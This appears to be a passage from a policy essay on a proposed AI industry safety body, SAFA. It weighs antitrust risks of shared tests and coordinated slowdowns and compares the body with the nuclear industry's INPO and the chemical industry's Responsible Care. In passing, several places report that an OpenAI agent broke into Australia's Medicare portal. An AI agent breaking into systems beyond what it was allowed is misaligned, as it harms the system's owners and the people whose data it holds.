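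In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a member of a private standards association was held liable. The association writes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt. When it was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, makers of steel tubing recruited about 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. Companies may generally lobby the government together, even for a law that hurts their competitors, and the steel company Allied Tube claimed this protection. The Court refused to extend it to votes in a private body whose members had money at stake.

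The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits the antitrust liability of standards bodies. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in time is liable for at most actual damages, rather than treble damages. To qualify, the body must follow an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. The Act doesn't protect the companies that take part in that process.

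SAFA would therefore be much more like the boiler society than FINRA. As the press described it in September, SAFA might not qualify under the 2004 Act, because nobody has reported an open process or a right of appeal. SAFA could add both through its by-laws. That would reduce its own exposure, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face treble damages.

### Warnings, tests and slowdowns

The companies take the least antitrust risk when they warn each other of threats. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, and Congress added an exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The exemption was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress passed short extensions into 2026. It would probably cover a description of how OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare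 portal, but probably not a finding that a model can help someone design a biological virus. Even without an exemption, such a warning seems unlikely to harm competition, as long as OpenAI left out the price and release date of its next model.

Shared tests carry more risk, though courts would normally apply the rule of reason. The main dangers are a test that favours the members' own models and an agreement to punish outsiders, such as a joint refusal to do business with an unassessed developer. SAFA's influence on smaller rivals would matter a lot, because courts are more suspicious of a group that controls something its competitors need.

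A European case shows that competitors can legally cooperate on technical standards but can't agree to hold back improvements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had discussed the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission did not object to their agreeing on a standard filler neck or on quality standards for the fluid. SAFA's founders all sell in Europe, so an American exemption wouldn't protect them there.

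Of these agreements, one to limit the pace of AI development carries the most antitrust risk. Hassabis wrote that his Standards Body might eventually coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers. A coordinated slowdown has the form of an agreement among competitors to produce less, and courts ordinarily find such agreements illegal without weighing the reasons for them.

The antitrust risk of a slowdown depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little antitrust risk, but a company may not stop if it expects its rivals to carry on. If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court could find it illegal per se. Felstead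 thinks a middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

Felstead also points out that the same measures that make a slowdown work help to prove an illegal agreement. Companies trust each other more if they make firm promises, check compliance and punish cheating, but a plaintiff could use all of this as evidence. If a SAFA member had to forfeit part of a deposit for releasing a model too early, the contract setting that penalty would be strong evidence of an agreement.

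A test standard is hard to distinguish from an agreement to slow down. Suppose SAFA's members promise each other not to release a model until it passes a test. If the test takes a week and any competent developer can pass, the promise looks like an ordinary safety standard. If nobody knows how to pass, it works as a pause. SAFA could lower the antitrust risk by publishing the results and letting each member decide what to do, though the results would then constrain members less.

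### The dispute over pacing

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, without stopping training altogether.

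In July, more than 1,200 of the industry's employees had already signed a petition for something similar, an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei recognised that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported the essay the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before beginning.

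On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

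The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on the executives' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance. It also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs want treble damages and an order against the slowdown. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

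The complaint is probably weakest on whether there was an agreement. Executives who say that the industry should slow down haven't promised to delay any particular model, and several companies can decide to be careful for the same reason without conspiring. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which is hard when nobody knows what models they would otherwise have had. Lehane's confirmation that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for weeks helps the plaintiffs more because it shows actual cooperation, although working on a standards body is different from agreeing to limit how fast they develop models.

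A company's public statements can expose it to an FTC case if they invite a competitor to raise prices, even if the competitor doesn't accept. The FTC can pursue such invitations under its own statute without proving an agreement. In 2010 it accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. U-Haul settled.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's current chairman, Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which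 he would give such powerful companies one.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable but doesn't prove much. A company can sincerely want to slow down and also fear losing customers if it does so alone. But as Felstead notes, a law requiring every developer to slow down would largely remove the need for an exemption, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The companies need an exemption mainly if they want to set the limits themselves, or if they think a law would come too late.

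In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Yet they suggest how the companies could structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership, so they evidently see some use in such talks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026. In it, a panel of antitrust experts with varied political views considered whether companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would help; at least one was open to an exemption. One expert warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards organisation could do useful work under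 existing law, which is encouraging for SAFA. A third objected to letting officials balance safety against competition at all, citing the engineers' case.

The experts seem right about common tests, since companies could learn from guidance how to run a fair process and which information to keep to themselves. Guidance would help less with an agreement to slow development, because subscribers could still sue even if officials promised not to.

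By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with outside evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and rules on the overall pace. It also described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Both approaches are much safer under antitrust law, since companies may lobby for a law together and a company acting alone has made no agreement.

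### What SAFA could do without a supervisor

Trump's support for self-policing under the White House accord wouldn't protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their plan to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorised it.

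Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. The options below differ in how much protection they would offer and who would have to act.

| Option | Who must act | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| **A federal supervisor like the SEC** | Congress | Probably the rules and conduct the agency actually supervises |
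| **A new exemption** | Congress | Whatever the law lists |
| **A Defense Production Act agreement** | The president and the attorney general | What companies do under an approved agreement |
| **State supervision** | A state legislature and a state agency | Conduct that the state authorises and actively supervises |
| **Notice under the 2004 Act** | SAFA | SAFA itself, against treble damages |
| **A business review letter** | The Justice Department | Nothing against private lawsuits; it says whether the department intends to sue |

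A proposal in Lawfare would create a new antitrust exemption modeled on the one for sharing cybersecurity information. This would suit warnings and test results, but it wouldn't allow competitors to agree to slow down AI development, because it would cover only information sharing.

The Defense Production Act is the fastest way to protect broader cooperation among competitors. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and ventilators. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose, and the FTC's chairman, currently Ferguson, helps to monitor the companies afterwards. An administration that dismisses the companies' request as an attempt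 to keep out competitors seems unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, propose relying on state law instead. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. The supervision requirement is demanding. North Carolina's dental board, which dentists controlled, told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied the board this exemption because no state official supervised that decision. California could pass a law authorising SAFA's standards, but it would also need officials who understood them well enough to overrule SAFA. That would give SAFA a government supervisor, which its founders had decided to do without.

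If SAFA starts without a supervisor, it can still lower the antitrust risk considerably. Its own staff, not its members, should collect confidential test results and remove prices and release dates before sharing anything. Outsiders should be able to comment on draft standards and appeal decisions. SAFA should also keep the pace of development off its meeting agendas. If a test revealed a danger that seemed to require all three founders to stop, SAFA could publish what was safe to publish and take the rest to the government. Until the government acted, each company would have to decide alone whether to wait.

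## Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Nuclear power and chemicals, which are also dangerous technologies, may be better guides than brokerage to what happens when AI companies police themselves. American companies in both industries began regulating themselves after a disaster, without a law like the Maloney Act. The owners of nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and several researchers consider it an unusually successful case of self-regulation. Chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, with no outside audits and almost no penalties, and it did little to reduce its members' pollution. SAFA would resemble INPO in its small membership and in the scale of the disasters it is meant to prevent, but its powers, as described so far, would be closer to those of early Responsible Care.

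### Why one accident threatened every owner

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and the accident caused no confirmed deaths, but the owner lost the reactor and spent about $1 billion on the clean-up.

Other owners suffered too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, paused new licences and ordered expensive changes across the country, and public opposition grew. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the industry then transformed its safety standards. The title refers to the owners' position after the accident, when the worst-run plant could ruin the best-run one.

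If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law also makes the owners of all reactors contribute, currently up to about $166 million per reactor. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that Congress added this duty in 1975, but the owners didn't start policing each other until they had seen a real accident. AI developers haven't yet had an accident on that scale.

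### How INPO inspects a plant

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), INPO reports having 22 members, including every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and about 375 staff, some on loan from the members. It also borrows hundreds of people from the industry each year for short visits.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The largest teams have 18 to 25 people, many of whom do the same jobs at other plants. They watch maintenance crews work and control-room operators handle a simulated emergency. The NRC checks whether a plant obeys federal rules, but INPO's standards often go further, so a plant can comply with the law and still do badly in the inspection. The team gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5, and presents its findings to the owner's chief executive in person.

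INPO keeps the ratings confidential, arguing that employees wouldn't speak frankly about their mistakes if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But this also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how it scored. However, if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

### Why the owners listen

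INPO has no legal authority over its members, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* noted in 1991, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. Once a year the industry's chief executives meet in a closed session where INPO ranks their companies from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

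Suspension from INPO could be costly because a company's insurance depends on its membership. Plant owners have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. Only INPO members can buy its policies, and INPO's ratings affect what they pay. Federal rules require owners to carry property insurance, so a company that lost its membership might have trouble keeping its plant open.

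Nuclear companies also listen to INPO because the NRC can shut their plants. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. Trout, citing Rees, reports that INPO got the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. By then the company needed the NRC's permission to restart its reactors, which made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore.

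INPO didn't have this much influence at first. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. SAFA's founders might need similar patience, though AI will probably change far more in five years than nuclear reactors did.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO's president explained its methods to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, called INPO's self-regulation a "great success" but said it complemented government regulation rather than replacing it, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The oil industry then set up its own safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group, although the commission had warned that lobbying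 compromised the group's work on safety. INPO doesn't lobby or promote nuclear power, a rule SAFA could easily copy.

### How well INPO has worked

American reactors run much more reliably than they did in 1979, and none has had an accident like Three Mile Island since. Wolak and Taylor, two Stanford economists who compared how finance and nuclear power regulate risk, think nuclear power has done so better, and give INPO part of the credit. But INPO's contribution is hard to measure, because every plant's owner belonged to it and there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and operators gained experience.

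INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that Nieh also justifies plans for fewer federal inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections could weaken INPO, because part of its influence comes from the NRC.

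INPO is having trouble recruiting newcomers, too. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, backed by Sam Altman, hoped to join during the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. Many of these companies are years from running a commercial plant, so they may still join. But SAFA would have to recruit companies with a similar start-up culture, and it couldn't offer them insurance or point to an equivalent of the NRC.

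### Whether AI developers are hostages too

Some evidence suggests that one AI developer's failure affects the others. After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the government announced safety duties for all frontier developers. A much worse incident could lead to bans or a collapse in public trust. Trout expects that the whole industry would suffer for one company's mistake, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.

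But nuclear owners had less reason than AI companies do to take risks at each other's expense. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety improvements from customers. Those customers couldn't switch to a company that had skipped the improvements, while a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude in a few minutes. A serious nuclear accident also destroys the owner's reactor, whereas an AI model would still work after helping someone make a biological weapon.

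Companies can share a danger and still not act carefully, as an example with invented numbers shows. Four developers are each about to release a model. A month of extra safety work would cost a developer $500 million and reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would cost each of the four $20 billion.

| | Cost to a developer that waits | Its gain from the lower risk | Net result |
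|---|---|---|---|
| **It waits alone** | $500 million | $200 million | Loses $300 million |
| **All four wait** | $500 million | $800 million | Gains $300 million |

A developer that waits alone also gives each competitor $200 million worth of protection, and may lose customers to them. All four would do better if they waited together, but they would need to trust one another, and antitrust law makes a binding agreement risky.

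Even well-intentioned developers could release a dangerous model. If five developers have similar dangerous models, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe, the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse. A body that shared test results could help even without a formal agreement, because a developer might change its mind after seeing what the others had found.

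A shared reputation can also tempt companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies started to come out. According to Trout, they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. If one SAFA member had a serious incident, the others might want to keep it quiet for the same reason.

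AI developers probably have enough in common to warn each other about break-ins and cooperate against the worst misuse. They have much less reason to trust each other over release dates, because a developer can win business when a cautious competitor delays.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a poisonous gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

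The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. The first audits in Google's FARO plan would have a similar weakness. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes.

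King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were generally large and owned about a third of the facilities.

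Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity instead of just adding up pounds of pollution. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They calculated how much a facility of a given size and type would be expected to release in a given year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that amount. They measured improvement mainly by the change in a company's average score from one year to the next.

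Responsible Care members started out polluting more than comparable companies and improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was statistically significant but small, about a tenth of the typical variation in companies' yearly improvement. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that relied on changes within each company, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this method had little data to draw on. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up improvement, and weaker evidence that the program slowed it. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half.

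King and Lenox suspect that the programme gave poor performers a "smoke screen". A heavy polluter could join, look much like its more careful competitors, and face less pressure from the public. SAFA could shield a careless developer in the same way if membership sounded impressive but required little.

### After the chemical companies accepted auditors

Economists later compared members' plants between 1988 and 2001 with similar plants owned by other companies. They estimated that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16% but reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. Both results could be right, because an explosion can wreck a company's own plant and attract news coverage, while slightly higher emissions do the company little harm. By the same logic, SAFA might do more to prevent the theft of its members' models than to protect outsiders from what the models can do.

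The association changed the programme in the 2000s. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's representative responded to new criticism from Lenox by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. The association later required independent auditors to certify every member's management system. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme.

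It is less clear how much certification reduced pollution. Emissions were already falling, and most members went through certification around the same time, so its effect is hard to isolate. Auditors certify that a company has a system for managing safety and pollution, which doesn't guarantee low emissions. The external audits under the White House accord will have the same limitation.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they began making in 2023. The best scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%. Unlike members of Responsible Care, members of the Frontier Model Forum tended to do well, but that doesn't show that joining improved them. They may already have been more careful, or better at publishing what they did.

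King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was weak because federal law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers. SAFA could start by publishing the number of serious incidents at each member company and how many days the company took to tell the victims. Outside researchers could then check whether members were improving, though they would also need figures from non-members to tell whether SAFA was the reason.

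### The four bodies compared

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | SAFA, from press reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of firms** | About 3,300 | 22 | About 180 | Three founders; other members undecided |
| **Main harm** | Customers lose money | A rare accident that endangers a region | Steady pollution and occasional accidents | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrolled agents |
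| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Peer pressure, higher insurance costs, suspension of membership | Expulsion from the trade association, never used | Nothing published |
| **Government backing** | A statute, with the SEC as supervisor | The NRC inspects plants and can close them | Agencies enforced pollution laws, but not the programme | None |

SAFA could come to resemble INPO, but if it started as the press has described it, it would probably perform more like Responsible Care. A small body can evidently influence powerful companies without a statute of its own. But King and Lenox think INPO may have succeeded because of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The US government's informal delays to some AI models are a weaker threat, because nothing ties them to SAFA's findings.

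Recent work on AI governance often favours the nuclear comparison. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because of the potential for catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) says researchers studying domestic AI safety regulation are quite optimistic about adapting methods from industries such as nuclear power. But much of this work draws on licensing, liability law and compulsory insurance, which SAFA's founders can't create by themselves.

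Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would use insurance to give a body like SAFA some of INPO's power. A law would require the main developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they owned together. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer that covered only that developer. The mutual would inspect its members and charge them more for dangerous practices. Trout hopes government approval would protect the mutual's safety work from antitrust claims.

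A mutual with three members couldn't spread the risk very far, though. If OpenAI caused $15 billion of damage, and the mutual had little capital or outside reinsurance, Google and Anthropic would have to pay most of the bill or let the insurer fail. Each member would therefore have a strong reason to inspect the others closely.
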